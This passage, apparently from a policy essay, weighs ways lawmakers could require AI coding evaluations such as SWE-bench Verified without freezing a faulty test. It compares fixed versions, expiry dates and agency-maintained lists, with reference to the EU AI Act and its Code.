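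But a faster group can choose badly. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro without a committee to slow it down, and soon had to withdraw the recommendation. Intermediaries need a quick way to retract tests as well as approve them. Some, such as consortia of AI companies, will have a stake in which tests are chosen, so a regulator that relies on their specifications should have somebody else audit them.

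### Requiring sound tests without freezing one

Lawmakers can require good testing in several ways. Suppose a law had required coding evaluations from August 2024, when SWE-bench Verified was new. The table shows how each way of writing that law would have affected developers after OpenAI's critical audit in February 2026.

| Legal requirement from August 2024 | Position after the February 2026 audit |
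|---|---|
| Use a valid and reproducible test | Developers must stop relying on Verified, but each chooses its own replacement |
| Use version 1 of Verified | Developers must keep using the faulty test until the law changes |
| Use the latest version of Verified | Developers must use whatever the maintainers publish |
| Use Verified for 12 months, renewable for another 12 | If renewed, the faulty test remains compulsory until August 2026 |
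| Use a test from an agency's list | The agency can remove Verified within weeks and add another test |

The EU Code uses validity rules, which last longest because they do not depend on any one test. However, a regulator has to judge whether each developer's method is good enough, which takes skilled staff, and different developers' results may not be comparable.

If a law refers to a particular version of a test, scores stay comparable and everyone knows what the law requires, but the version's known faults become legal requirements too. Referring to the latest version avoids this problem, but lets the test's maintainers change what the law requires without being accountable for it. They might also change the test so much that old and new scores can't be compared, or stop maintaining it.

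The AI Act shows how a technical detail fixed in law can become outdated. When the EU adopted the Act's threshold of 10^25 calculations, only a handful of models exceeded it. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected its rules to cover 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to use its powers to update it.

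With an expiry date, the named test stops being compulsory unless someone makes a case for renewing it. A date known in advance also helps users switch together, because each knows when the others will be free to move. The period has to match how long the test stays useful. The Code's drafters suggested regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Two years is reasonable for rules on validity but too long for a coding benchmark. With a short period, however, developers may be left without a common test if no successor is ready.

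A delegated list, which an agency maintains under powers granted by the legislature, can change fastest. The agency could include several tests, so that developers don't all prepare for the same one, and set conditions for removal in advance. It might drop a benchmark once the leading models' scores are indistinguishable, or once an independent audit finds faults in more than 10% of its tasks. But a place on the list would be valuable to a test's maker, and companies would lobby over it. An understaffed agency might also leave old tests in place because removing them takes work.

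The best arrangement is probably to put the validity rules in the law and let an agency keep a short list of tests, each expiring after about a year. If a listed test fails early or expires without a successor, the validity rules still apply. For a few months around each change, developers could run both the old and new tests so that researchers can link the scores. The agency should also be able to choose some tests without telling developers in advance, and run them itself. That would make it harder for a company to prepare only for the listed tests, but the agency would need more evaluators than the AI Office had in the summer of 2026.
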